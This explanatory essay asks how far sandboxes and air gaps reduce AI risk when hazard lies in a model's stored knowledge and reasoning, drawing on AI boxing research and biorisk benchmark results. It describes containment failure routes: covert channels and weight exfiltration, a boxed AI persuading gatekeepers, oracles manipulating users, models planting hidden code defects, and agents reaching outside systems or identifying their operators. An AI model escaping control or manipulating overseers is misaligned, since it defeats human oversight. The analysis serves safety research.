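# The limits of network isolation when an AI model's risk comes from what it knows and can work out

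## How a language model stores facts, reasons and uses tools

Network isolation means running an AI system with no connections to outside networks, or only tightly restricted ones. One common form is the sandbox, a computing environment that limits which files, programs and connections the system can reach. A stricter form is the air gap, where the computer has no network link to the outside and data moves only when people carry it. Both come from ordinary computer security, where the usual worry is that malicious code will get in or secrets will get out. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, raises a further worry because it may already hold dangerous information, or be able to work it out, before anyone connects it to a network. Whether isolation reduces this risk depends on where the model's abilities come from.

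### What the weights hold

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next token. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. A program picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the function again, repeating these steps until the answer is complete.

The function's output depends on its weights, also called parameters, which are billions of numbers that set the strength of the connections between simple processing units. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers set them. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples of text and other data, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model's output is wrong. This takes weeks or months on tens or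 hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model with selected examples and with rewards for good outputs. The finished model contains the weights that the training documents helped to set, not a searchable library of the documents themselves.

A language model can store a large number of facts in its parameters. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) used controlled sets of simple facts, such as (USA, capital, Washington D.C.), and estimated that a model can store 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. At that rate, a model with 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, can store 14 billion bits, or 1.75 gigabytes. The paper estimates that this is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random data, which has no patterns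 to generalise from, so the models could only memorise it. Capacity levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Both figures are upper limits, so a model with room for Wikipedia does not necessarily contain it.

Facts are harder to fit into a small model than skills are. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, gives the example of the year in which some institution opened. General knowledge might narrow it to between 1500 and 2025, but picking out one of those roughly 500 years takes about 9 more bits of information (2 to the 9th power is 512). Reasoning can't supply those bits, so the model must have stored the year. Li tested models on 1,400 factual questions of graded obscurity and found that, across 93 models with published sizes, scores rose with the logarithm of the parameter count. Newer models did no detectably better than older ones of the same size. In contrast, developers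 have kept fitting more skill at reasoning and following instructions into fewer parameters.

Li also tracked what models could recall about one obscure subject, an annual hacking contest run by a Chinese university. In May 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o could state that the university ran the contest, but it made up the names of the challenges. In February 2025, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed nineteen real ones.

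### The knowledge cutoff and the unplugged cable

A model's knowledge cutoff is the date at which its training data ends. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page lists a June 2026 cutoff for the model, which the company released on 1 September 2026. Anthropic lists the same cutoff for the later Claude Fable 5.2. Without an outside source, a copy of either model would have no information about the second half of 2026.

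A model's reported cutoff date is only a rough guide to how recent its knowledge is. *Dated Data* (2024) tested models' knowledge of particular sources, such as successive versions of Wikipedia, and found that the effective cutoff often differed drastically from the one the developer reported, partly because bulk copies of the web contain material that does not match the date on the copy. Asking the model does not settle the date either. For Claude Sonnet 4, *LLMLagBench* (2025) reported that the developer gave January 2025 and the model gave April 2024, while the benchmark's own measurements pointed to February 2023 and December 2024.

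The model keeps whatever it absorbed in training, because its weights are a file. Anyone with the file and a large enough computer can run the model without a network connection, since running it is arithmetic on numbers already in the machine's memory. Google's *Gemma 4* announcement describes small models that work completely offline on phones and on the Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist's computer the size of a bank card. Shirodkar (2025), a Google vice president, announced that customers could also have the larger Gemini models, the company's leading family, on their own premises, using a platform that has an air-gapped version.

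A model keeps its knowledge when it is installed on a classified network, as o3 did at Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory. Keating (2026), in *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, described an OpenAI representative arriving under armed guard with the model's weights in locked metal briefcases; van der Weij quotes the passage in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) reported that by August 2025 o3 was running on its Venado supercomputer, which had moved to a classified network.

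An isolated model's stored knowledge goes out of date. Developers cannot send updates over the network, so someone has to carry in new weights or documents. Even a connected model does not normally change its weights when it uses the web. A web search only adds new text to the model's input for the length of a task.

### Working an answer out

Inference means running a trained model, and inference compute is the computation this takes. Engineers often measure it in tokens, because each new token requires another pass through the network. A model makes very few passes if it answers immediately and many more if it first writes out intermediate text, called a chain of thought. Each step it writes becomes part of the text it uses to produce the next. *ThinkRetrieve* (2026) represents this process as x → z → y, where x is the prompt, z is the reasoning and y is the answer.

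A riddle from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* shows the difference. Something is dark in the morning light, lives up high until someone grinds it, and sits dry until someone drowns it. One system answers straight away: a sugar cube. It then defends the answer line by line, explaining that a white cube looks dark once it sits in coffee. A reasoning system, which writes a chain of thought before it answers, goes about it like this:

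1. It turns each line into a clue: dark in the morning, high and then worn down, dry and then wet.
2. It proposes a pencil, coffee beans and a candle.
3. It compares these with the clues and drops the pencil and the candle, because height and drowning have little to do with how people make or use them.
4. It adds that "morning light" suits coffee, and answers: a coffee bean.

The reasoning is imperfect, since it puts the beans "high on a shelf" when the riddle's author more likely meant a plant. The two answers also come from different systems, so the pair is an illustration, not a controlled experiment. Still, nothing in those four steps came from a search. The system had learned the facts it needed about pencils, candles and coffee in training, and the extra work went into comparing them with the clues.

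Step 3 is a small example of reflection, in which a model reviews and revises its own earlier reasoning. Developers can prompt a model to reflect more. *ThinkRetrieve* describes a procedure that replaces the single z with a chain, x → z₁ → z₂ → … → zₖ → y. At each link, the controlling program holds back the final answer and inserts an instruction such as "Wait" or "Think more". This instruction is the only outside input between steps, and it contains no information about the problem.

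Step-by-step reasoning began as a prompting trick. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recounts how Wei and colleagues showed models a few worked examples with the reasoning written out, and how Kojima and colleagues got a similar effect by adding "Let's think step by step" to the question. Developers now train models to reason this way, with the clearest improvements in mathematics, coding and science. Because one early mistake can spoil the reasoning that follows, extra computing can also be used to explore several lines of reasoning, not just to extend one. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) distinguishes between extending one attempt, sampling many complete attempts and then voting on them or checking them, and searching among half-finished answers. On many current Claude models, customers can control part of this with a setting that Anthropic calls effort.

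A language model's reasoning does not always appear in the text it writes. For Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers examined a model's internal activity as it named the capital of the state where Dallas is located. They found activity for "Dallas is in Texas", which then connected to "the capital of Texas is Austin". When they replaced the Texas activity with California's, the answer changed to Sacramento. So the model was combining two stored facts without writing out any steps. On a hard cosine problem, the model wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of it. A chain of thought is useful evidence about how a model reached its answer, but it is incomplete and sometimes false.

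### Tools that need a network and tools that do not

By itself, a model only produces text. It cannot open a file or visit a website, so developers wrap it in a program called scaffolding. When the model's text contains a request in an agreed format, such as to run a command, the scaffolding runs the command and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. Anything the scaffolding can operate on the model's behalf is called a tool. When this loop runs for many rounds towards a goal, the model and scaffolding together are called an AI agent. The scaffolding sets all the permissions, so the same model can chat with users in one product and edit a company's software in another.

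Some tools, such as web search, need a network connection, but many others do not. Anthropic's *Code execution tool* lets Claude write programs, run them and work with files inside a container, a sealed-off computing environment. The container has no internet access, so Claude is limited to the software libraries that Anthropic installed beforehand. OpenAI's *Code Interpreter* is similar, and OpenAI notes that a model whose code fails can keep rewriting and rerunning it until it succeeds. Google's *Bringing Gemma 4 12B to your laptop* describes a model that writes code and uses tools on an ordinary personal computer.

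"Offline" can mean either tool-free or network-free. A tool-free model has no external programs, only its weights and whatever it writes to itself. A network-free system has no outside connections but may have any number of local programs. Suppose one of these is a compiler, which turns written code into something a machine can run. The model writes a program, the compiler reports an error on line 40, the model rewrites that line, and the second version compiles. The model has found out something that was not in its weights, without using a network. Similarly, if someone copies a technical library onto the disk before sealing the machine, the system can still look things up.

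Confusing the two conditions leads to bad inferences about safety. A test without tools is weak evidence of what a model can do on a sealed machine with a compiler, and tends to underestimate the model's capabilities there.

### Three sources of capability

An AI system's abilities depend on what its weights store, how much it computes while answering, and what it can look up or act on. These can partly substitute for one another. For example, a model can recall the product of two numbers, work it out in writing, or use a calculator. But if a model has not stored the founding year of an obscure museum, it has to look the year up, because it cannot work it out by reasoning.

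Different decisions govern a model's weights, its computing and its access to tools. Training fixes the weights, and the operator's hardware and budget limit the computing. Connections, files and local programs determine what the system can fetch or act on. Isolation directly affects only this access, and only partly, because an isolated machine still has its own disk and compiler.

Isolation also has indirect effects, such as letting the weights go out of date and keeping a system from borrowing computing power elsewhere. The lack of outside computing power matters a lot for a phone but much less at Los Alamos, which has 2,560 of Nvidia's Grace Hopper superchips on the classified side of the barrier.

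Suppose network isolation works perfectly, so the system can't receive anything from outside networks or act on them, but its weights and computing budget are unchanged. How much of the risk would that remove?

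## What network isolation blocks and what it lets through

The risk that remains when a barrier works perfectly depends on what it blocks. Engineers use "isolated" for several arrangements that do not all block the same things.

### Degrees of isolation

A sandbox does not have to cut off network access. *Incident Report* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes cyber-security tests in which AI agents worked inside virtual machines, which are simulated computers running on real ones. The virtual machines kept the agents away from the institute's other systems, but the testers left internet access open so that the agents could download tools.

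A tighter arrangement is an allowlist, which blocks every site or service that isn't on an approved list. A coding agent, for example, might be able to reach only one library of software packages. How much this stops depends on what is on the list. A site that only serves files lets information in, while a site where visitors can post also lets an agent send data out and act on the world.

The container in which Claude runs its programs is an example of a machine with no outside connections. Claude's weights are on other machines, so isolating the container doesn't protect them, and they need separate protection.

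The strictest form of isolation is an air gap around a whole installation, including the model's weights. Machines inside may still exchange data with one another, as they do on a classified network. Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016), in *The AGI Containment Problem*, warn that an air gap is harder to maintain than it sounds. Developers may add connections to get around a technical problem, and a program could in principle send a message through the radio signals a computer emits.

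| Arrangement | Fetching information | Acting on outside systems | Copying the weights out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox with open internet | Possible | Possible | Possible, if the system can read the weights |
| Allowlist | From listed sites | On listed sites | Through a listed site that accepts uploads |
| No outside connections | From local files only | Blocked | Blocked, if the weights are behind the same barrier |
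| Air gap around everything | From whatever people carry in | Only through people | Only on a drive that someone carries out |

Blocking a system from fetching outside information still leaves it with what it already knows and any information available inside the barrier, which can be more than the operators think. In April 2026 AISI described putting an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite the institute's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the organisation by name, inferred who one of the operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

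The clearest benefit of network isolation is that it stops an AI agent from acting on outside systems. Without a connection, the agent cannot send an email, log in to a bank or attack a server, even if it knows exactly how.

Isolation also makes the weights much harder to copy, whether by a thief or by the model itself, partly because the file is so large. A small model with 7 billion parameters takes up 14 gigabytes if each parameter is stored in 16 bits, while a 1,000-word answer takes up about 6 kilobytes. Smuggling that model out through its answers would take more than two million of them. A barrier that lets through only ordinary text is therefore a serious obstacle to stealing weights, but it does not stop a page of instructions from getting out.

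### What still crosses

Even a flawless air gap lets through the permitted output, meaning the answers, code or reports that people set the system up to produce, and whatever people carry away on paper, on a drive or in their heads. A chemist who reads a procedure on the screen of an air-gapped computer can write it down at home. The locked briefcases that brought o3's weights into Los Alamos would work equally well for carrying data out.

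An operator can search bags and ban portable drives, but blocking the system's permitted output would defeat the purpose of running it.

### From confined programs to boxed AI

Long before language models existed, Lampson (1973) asked in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* how a customer could run someone else's program on confidential data without the data reaching the program's owner. The simplest rule he considered was total isolation, under which the confined program never calls any other program. He judged this "quite impractical" because it would have to forbid even innocent-looking requests to the operating system, since these can leak information.

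Lampson sorted the leaks into three kinds:

- **Storage:** the program writes data somewhere that another program can read later.
- **Legitimate channels:** the program hides data in something it is supposed to send. His example is the bill. The owner has to receive a copy, and the exact amount could encode part of the customer's data.
- **Covert channels:** the program signals through something that nobody designed to carry information, such as how heavily it loads the machine.

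Lampson estimated that restricting the form of the bill could cut that leak to a few bits or tens of bits. To cut the leak to zero, the customer would have to work out the bill herself and leave the owner to accept or reject it.

Under Lampson's definition, a confined program must not transmit information to any other program except its caller, so the customer who runs it still gets everything it produces. This exception matters a great deal for language models, because much of the worry is about what the caller receives. Lampson did see that the output itself might hurt the customer, because the program might not do what its owner advertised. He thought this had no general technical solution short of certifying the program, and he concentrated on leaks instead.

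Writers on advanced AI have studied the same problem under the name "boxing". In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that there are considerable challenges even with an Oracle AI, a system that only answers questions. Armstrong and O'Rorke gave one reason in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017): most Oracles would have a motive to gain more control over the world, and could try to get it by manipulating users through their answers. Babcock and colleagues recount the usual evidence, a role-play in which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky played a boxed AI and persuaded people playing its gatekeepers to let him out, although they had a financial stake in refusing. Others later repeated the result. Because people played both roles, these games are better evidence about how gatekeepers behave than about how an AI would.

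One response is to make the answers very small. Yampolskiy (2012), in *Leakproofing the singularity*, proposed a protocol built on "safe questions", questions that a person could answer without the AI's help. Suppose a scientist has two candidate cures for cancer that she considers equally likely to work, and each takes three years to test. She asks the AI which to test first. The reply fits in a single bit, too little to hide a message in, and it could save her three years. Häggström (2018), in *Strategies for an unfriendly oracle AI with reset button*, considered a stricter arrangement, in which the AI can only answer yes or no and the operators reset it after every reply. The reset serves the same purpose as Lampson's requirement that a confined program keep no memory between calls.

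Under Yampolskiy's rule, people may ask the system only what they could find out for themselves, so it can save them time but can never tell them anything beyond their reach. Babcock and colleagues classify restrictions like this as "heavy" containment, meaning that they severely hinder the AI's usefulness or development. Light containment is about as much trouble as using a software library, and medium containment involves a noticeable sacrifice.

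Limiting how many bits can leak does not by itself limit harm. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) revisits Lampson's bill with learned AI agents in place of the program and its owner. An ordinary program has no reason to leak one part of a customer's record rather than another, but two capable agents that both understand which fact would do the most damage can use the whole channel to send it. If that fact is whether the customer has a certain diagnosis, one bit may be enough.

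Schroeder de Witt's argument is conceptual and concerns agents that coordinate with each other. But the gap he describes between the amount of information sent and the harm it can do is, if anything, wider when a person asks a question, because the question already identifies the fact that matters. A one-bit answer could save the scientist three years, and it could save the same amount of time for someone choosing between two weapon designs.

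He also says that a limit on capacity works when the harm is spread over many bits. That is true of a stolen model, since a thief needs gigabytes of it, but usually not of a dangerous answer.

### Containment as a testing tool

The boxing proposals closest to engineering had a narrower aim than protecting the world from a finished product. Babcock and colleagues wanted a container for testing an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with roughly human ability across most tasks, that researchers did not yet understand. Besides blocking unintended channels, it had to protect the logs from tampering, support tripwires that shut the system down, make every run repeatable, restore the hardware to a clean state afterwards, and keep separate experiments from communicating.

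That list explains why they thought little of air gaps on their own. In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017), the same three researchers say that a laboratory can simply disconnect the machine, but that this does nothing to protect the tests, the monitoring or the hardware. They also accept that containment is not a long-term solution to AI safety. They want it as a tool for developing systems with better properties, such as a willingness to let people correct them. Developers still have to decide who may talk to the AI and about what, because the container only enforces that policy.

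Turchin (2021), in *Catching Treacherous Turn*, collected more than 50 boxing ideas and arranged them in four levels of defence modelled on a nuclear power plant. He treats boxing as an extra, local measure, since other developers may not use it. He also calculates that if each answer from a very capable system carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster, the chance of getting through 1,000 questions safely is about 90% (0.9999 to the power of 1,000). That might be tolerable for a machine that a few scientists consult on major problems. At a million questions, the same risk per answer gives an expected 100 disasters, so limiting the number of questions works only for a system that people hardly use.

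### Whether a filter could judge the output

If answers have to leave, the natural next step is to check them on the way out. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, argue that no check can be perfect. Their proof borrows from Alan Turing's result of 1936 that no program can work out, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop or run for ever. It goes as follows:

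1. Suppose that someone has written a procedure, Harm(R, D), which always finishes and always determines correctly whether running program R on input D will harm people.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Build a new program, HaltHarm, which runs T on I and then, if T ever stops, does something harmful.
3. HaltHarm harms people if T stops on I, and otherwise it does not.
4. Applying Harm to HaltHarm would therefore reveal whether T stops. Turing proved that no procedure can do this in every case, so Harm cannot exist.

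The proof is sound, but it establishes less than the title suggests. Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable only if some control strategy stops it from acting when it would do harm and lets it act whenever it would not. A filter can meet the first requirement by giving up the second. At the extreme, it could block everything. A less restrictive filter could spend ten minutes trying to show that an output is harmless and refuse the output if it fails. Given HaltHarm, this filter would often run out of time and refuse, which would be correct if T stops and unnecessary if it doesn't. Turing's theorem does not rule out such a filter, because it never has to decide every case.

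Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that approximate solutions may be possible, with an error rate that is "arbitrarily small, yet positive". They are more pessimistic about formal verification, which proves that a program behaves correctly. It works only for restricted kinds of program and input, and a superintelligent machine would take in the state of the whole world.

A filter can read a present-day language model's whole answer, because the answer is a finite piece of text. But the text may not reveal whether the answer will lead to harm, which depends on who receives it and what they do next. A strict filter will refuse many chemists with honest questions, while a lenient one will let some dangerous answers through. Computability theory offers little help in deciding how strict the filter should be.

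In their proof, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that running T does no harm, because a Turing machine (the mathematical model of a computer that they use) has no contact with the outside world. All the harm in their construction comes from the act at the end. Likewise, what a sealed language model computes has no consequences until somebody reads the result.

### The argument against relying on isolation

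The case for thinking that isolation misses an important part of the risk has five premises:

1. Isolation acts on connections. It changes what a system can fetch, reach and send over a network.
2. The hazardous facts are already in the model's weights.
3. Reasoning can turn those facts into usable capability, such as a working plan or program, without a connection.
4. A useful system must deliver answers to people.
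5. A delivered answer can lead to harm.

If all five are true, isolation does little to reduce the risk from a model's answers. In 2026, several developers and evaluators reported that agents had reached outside systems during tests, but the argument applies even if isolation prevents such failures.

The premises are not equally secure. The premise that isolation acts on connections is close to a definition, though an isolated model also goes out of date and cannot use outside computing power. It is well established that weights hold facts, but they may not hold the particular facts a dangerous project needs, and the model may not recall them reliably. The claim about reasoning is the most contestable. It could hold for a short computer program, which a model can run and correct on a sealed machine, but not for a laboratory procedure that depends on skills nobody has written down.

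Some uses of a model do not require delivering its answers to users. A laboratory that tests a model for dangerous abilities can run it behind an air gap, release only a score and delete the rest. Very little information can then get out through the model's answers, so isolation achieves most of what people hope for. Babcock and colleagues had roughly this use in mind. Chatbots and research assistants are different because they have to give users their answers.

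The last premise, "can lead to harm", is a modest claim, because one bad answer in a million would make it true. The size of the risk depends on how often people ask for dangerous help, how much better the answers are than what they could find elsewhere, and what other obstacles they face.

Defenders of isolation sometimes argue that an AI must influence the external world to pose a risk. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Why isn't AI containment the primary AI safety strategy*, makes this argument and adds that strict air-gapping with controlled local channels can "essentially eliminate" the risk of the AI leaking out directly. Both claims are compatible with the five premises, and the second covers only direct leaks. To keep the AI from persuading staff to release it, the post recommends training them to resist persuasion and having them work in shifts, so that nobody spends too long with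 it. These precautions are sensible against a manipulative AI, but they don't stop a staff member from asking for something dangerous and getting it.

### Untrustworthy models and untrustworthy users

Most of the boxing literature is about an untrustworthy model run by trustworthy people. The model has goals its operators don't share, and the barrier is there to keep it from achieving them. Isolation does a lot in this case, because the model cannot contact accomplices, hire computing power or copy itself to another machine. It can act only through its permitted output, either by persuading its readers or by giving them something flawed, such as code with a hidden defect that they later install elsewhere.

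Network isolation does not separate the model from an untrustworthy user, who sits at the keyboard inside the barrier and receives the model's output as the designers intended. If the model is perfectly obedient, it will help that user do harm.

The clearest case is a person who runs an open-weight model, one whose weights the developer has published for anyone to download, on a computer with no network connection. The model is isolated by any technical standard, but the person still gets every answer it gives, and the developer can't monitor it. Open-weight models can also be capable. AISI found in 2026 that two of them, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber-security tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier.

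It is hard to judge how safe an isolated model is without knowing whom the isolation is supposed to stop. An air gap in a private flat restricts only the machine, whereas a weapons laboratory with an air gap also restricts people, by vetting staff and posting guards at the door.

### Putting numbers on what remains

Simple arithmetic shows how much turns on the mix of risks. Suppose that harm can reach the world by several separate paths. Let *s* be a path's share of the total risk before isolation, so that all the shares add up to 1, and let *e* be the fraction of that path's risk that isolation removes. Then:

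remaining share of risk = sum of (1 − *e*) × *s* over all the paths

The figures in the table are invented, based on the assumption that isolation removes 95% of the risk from network action, 80% of the risk from weight theft, and none of the risk from answers. The first system might be an agent with wide permissions, and the second an adviser on a hazardous technical subject.

| Path | Fraction removed (*e*) | First system: share before | First system: left after | Second system: share before | Second system: left after |
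|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network action | 0.95 | 50% | 2.5% | 20% | 1% |
| Weight theft | 0.8 | 20% | 4% | 10% | 2% |
| Answers | 0 | 30% | 30% | 70% | 70% |
| Total | | 100% | 36.5% | 100% | 73% |

The same barrier removes nearly two-thirds of the risk from the first system and barely a quarter from the second. A perfect barrier, with *e* at 1 for both network action and weight theft, would not remove much more. It would still leave 30% of the risk in the first case and 70% in the second. As long as isolation does nothing about answers, the remaining risk cannot fall below the share that comes from answers, and additional spending on the barrier removes less and less risk.

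These percentages are shares of each system's own risk. If the second system was much less dangerous to begin with, 73% of its risk could still be smaller than 36.5% of the first system's.

The formula also assumes that the paths are separate, but they overlap slightly. Someone who steals the weights can ask the stolen copy for as many answers as they like, so an analyst has to count that harm only once, under either theft or answers. People also adapt to barriers, so a thief who cannot get the weights over the network may bribe an employee instead. A value of *e* estimated before the barrier went up will then be too high.

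The zero for answers is the most doubtful figure in the table, and it could overstate the benefit of isolation. If taking a model offline also removes monitoring that used to catch some misuse, the risk from answers goes up and *e* is negative. If *e* were −0.1, the second system would keep 80% of its original risk instead of 73%.

The assumption that isolation removes none of the risk from answers could instead be too pessimistic. A model that cannot look anything up may give worse answers, including to dangerous questions. If isolation removed a fifth of the risk from answers, the second system's remaining share would drop to 59%. The right value depends on how much a model needs to look up.

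## What a model knows without looking anything up

A sealed model can pass on a dangerous fact only if the fact is in its weights and the model can retrieve it. The usual term, "latent knowledge", does not distinguish these two conditions. It can mean information the weights encode, information the model can state when prompted well, or information it can apply to a task, such as working out why an experiment failed. A test for one of these is often poor evidence about the others.

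### Encoding, stating and applying

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, measuring whether a model encoded a fact separately from whether it could state it. To test encoding, they gave the model the original passage, cut off just before the fact, and checked whether it could supply what came next. A model counted as knowing the fact only if it could also answer ordinary questions about it, in two phrasings and in both directions. For example, a model may be able to state that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, yet fail when asked which famous band first played there.

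GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, among the strongest models in the study, encoded 95–98% of the facts. Models of this class failed on 26–34% of the facts when they had to answer at once, and on 11–12% when they could reason first. Part of the gap between encoding and knowing comes from the definitions, because a model had to succeed on only one of two tasks to count as encoding a fact, but on all four questions to count as knowing it. But in models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts they encoded but could not state directly, and no more than 20% of those they did not encode. Writing out its reasoning seems to help a model recall facts it already encodes.

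The gap can be much wider than that. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, put about 1,700 questions to three small open-weight models, such as who wrote a certain book, and collected 1,000 answers to each. They then trained a simple classifier to judge from a model's internal activity whether an answer was right. For each question they calculated:

K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) ÷ (all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer)

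If K is 1, every correct answer ranks above every wrong one. The researchers calculated K from the classifier's scores and from the probabilities visible in the model's output, and the classifier's K was 40% higher on average. For 9% of the questions, the model never produced the right answer in 1,000 attempts, but when the researchers added that answer by hand, the classifier ranked it above every wrong one.

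Anyone questioning such a model would conclude that it did not have the fact. In practice they would be nearly right, because the classifier can only recognise an answer that somebody else supplies. But if someone later finds a prompt or training method that brings the fact out, that technique will work just as well on a machine with no network.

A model may also withhold something that it could easily state, because its developer trained it to refuse. SecureBio, an organisation that tests AI models for biological risks, found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of a test on laboratory work with dangerous pathogens. On the few questions it did answer, it scored higher than OpenAI's much newer GPT-5.5. As Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* explains, refusals and filters leave the stored knowledge as it was, so a user who gets around them has access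 to all of it. (Researchers are also working on ways to remove the knowledge itself.)

A model that can state facts may not be able to use them. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, compares its open-weight model Beam with 12 others. Beam came first on the same pathogen test, with 61%, but eleventh on a computer exercise in planning how to assemble a piece of DNA. It passed 82% of its attempts at the exercise, while three other models passed all of theirs. The ranking is rough because the exercise used only ten DNA sequences, but four of Beam's five failures were faulty designs and one was a refusal.

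In 2021 Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu posed a separate problem about honesty, called "eliciting latent knowledge", which asks how to get a model to report truthfully what it knows, even where people cannot check. In their example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault and a thief may have tampered with the cameras. The AI may have worked out that the diamond is gone and still say it is there, as the camera picture suggests. The worry with an isolated model is nearly the reverse, that it will report hazardous knowledge truthfully.

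### Closed-book tests of specialists' knowledge

In a closed-book test, a model answers from its weights alone. SecureBio's 2025 Virology Capabilities Test is one of the biology tests that developers use most. Its 322 questions are about fixing laboratory experiments that have gone wrong, and they exclude overtly hazardous material. Each question describes a situation, sometimes with an image, and lists four to ten statements. A response earns credit only if it selects every true statement and no false one. With ten statements, there are more than 1,000 possible selections, so a random guess is very unlikely to be right.

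According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), 36 expert virologists averaged 22.1%. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* adds that the experts had internet access and answered questions in their own sub-fields. Their average is low partly because the marking is all-or-nothing. A virologist who judges five of six statements correctly scores zero on that question, although her advice might still rescue the experiment.

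The best models now score more than twice as high. SecureBio measured 52.0% for GPT-5.5 in April 2026, higher than every expert who had taken the test. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives about 54% for that model, which OpenAI released to selected organisations in June. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, scored 55.8%. OpenAI also gives an upper estimate of 63.1%, which counts every refusal as a correct answer.

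*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) found that developers' reports generally described test conditions poorly, so it is not always clear whether such scores are closed-book. The *Beam Model Technical Report* is more explicit. On the four knowledge tests below, all by SecureBio, Reflection gave each of the 13 open-weight models a single turn, with no tools and no worked examples.

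| Test | Questions | Subject | Expert reference | Beam | Best of the 13 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (text-only part, July 2026 version) | 107 | Fixing virology experiments | 21.1% | 52% | 56.4% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 100 | Laboratory work with pathogens of concern | 31% | 61% | 61% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 200 | Routine laboratory methods | 33% | 48.5% | 59.3% |
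| World-Class Biology | 96 | Rare specialist knowledge | 14% | 37.9% | 47.9% |

For the virology test, the expert reference is the score experts achieved. For the other three tests, it is a score that SecureBio reports as better than the median or mean expert's. All 13 models beat the reference on the pathogen test, where the weakest model scored 48.3%. People can run all of these models offline, though Beam, with 501 billion parameters, is far too large for a phone.

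Three of the four tests supply the statements and ask the model to pick out the true ones. This could inflate scores, because Calderon and colleagues found that models can often recognise an answer among several options even when they can't produce it. The fourth test, World-Class Biology, requires free-form answers, and Beam still scored well over twice the expert reference, while GPT-5.6 Sol reached 68%. The grading is less certain, though, because Reflection had three language models mark the answers against the experts' notes.

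OpenAI has also tested models on laboratory procedures that are not available online. Scientists wrote out 52 protocols they had used themselves, introduced errors and described the failed results. GPT-6 Astra scored 48.4% at finding and fixing the errors, against 36.4% for an expert at the 80th percentile. On a similar test built from well-known published protocols, it scored 41.4%, below the equivalent expert score of 54%. The model seems to be applying general knowledge of how such experiments fail, because if it were only reciting documents, it would probably compare better with experts on the published protocols, not worse. The two tests used different questions and different experts, so they don't show that obscurity helps the model.

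An older benchmark, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy from 2024, is an easier test made up of four-option questions on biology, chemistry and cyber-security. Its writers left out the most sensitive information and asked about prerequisite or neighbouring knowledge instead. The chemistry part has 408 questions. To score models on these for the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Reflection compared the probabilities that each model gave to the letters A, B, C and D, without having it write an answer. The 13 models scored between 58.6% and 78.2%, where guessing would give 25%. These scores are good evidence that the weights encode much of the material, but little evidence of whether a model could explain or use it.

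### Right answers and invented ones

Scores on specialist tests show little about how often a model makes up an answer when it lacks the right one. Researchers measure this with short factual questions that have a single right answer. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) is a set of 1,000 such questions for models without tools. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes a set whose answers all appear in Wikipedia, so a model that gets one wrong was probably trained on the fact but failed to recall it.

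Recent models answer more of these questions correctly than earlier ones did, but they still make up many answers. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 tests, reports that Claude Mythos Preview correctly answered 60.1% of the company's own set of questions without web search, compared with 41% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. It was unsure about 12.9% and got the other 27% wrong, so nearly a third of its definite answers were wrong. Anthropic chose hard questions, and the error rate in ordinary use is presumably much lower.

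Better factual recall does not necessarily make a model better at declining to answer when it doesn't know. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Claude Fable 5 ranked first for factual recall on a benchmark called AA-Omniscience, but only fifteenth for avoiding false answers when it did not know. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, declined to answer less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5. It gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was about the same.

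A model's invented answers give some protection against misuse, because a person following a long procedure may not notice that one step is false. This protection is weaker when errors are easier to find. A user can spot a false claim about a programming language as soon as the program fails to run, but might discover one about a chemical process only after weeks of work or an injury. An air gap around the model also does not stop the user from checking the answer online at home.

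### What weights cannot hold

Even the largest model's weights will lack some information, and isolation reduces what the model can do by preventing it from looking that information up. The simplest example is anything that happened after the knowledge cutoff, such as the announcement of a new software flaw. An isolated model might find the flaw itself if the program's code is on its disk, but it couldn't know that attackers were already using it.

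Most private data is missing from the weights too. A company's network plans or a laboratory's notebooks will be there only if they leaked into the training data. A user can undo much of the effect of isolation by typing the information in or copying it onto the machine. The test questions, for example, described the scientists' unpublished protocols, which were not in GPT-6 Astra's training data.

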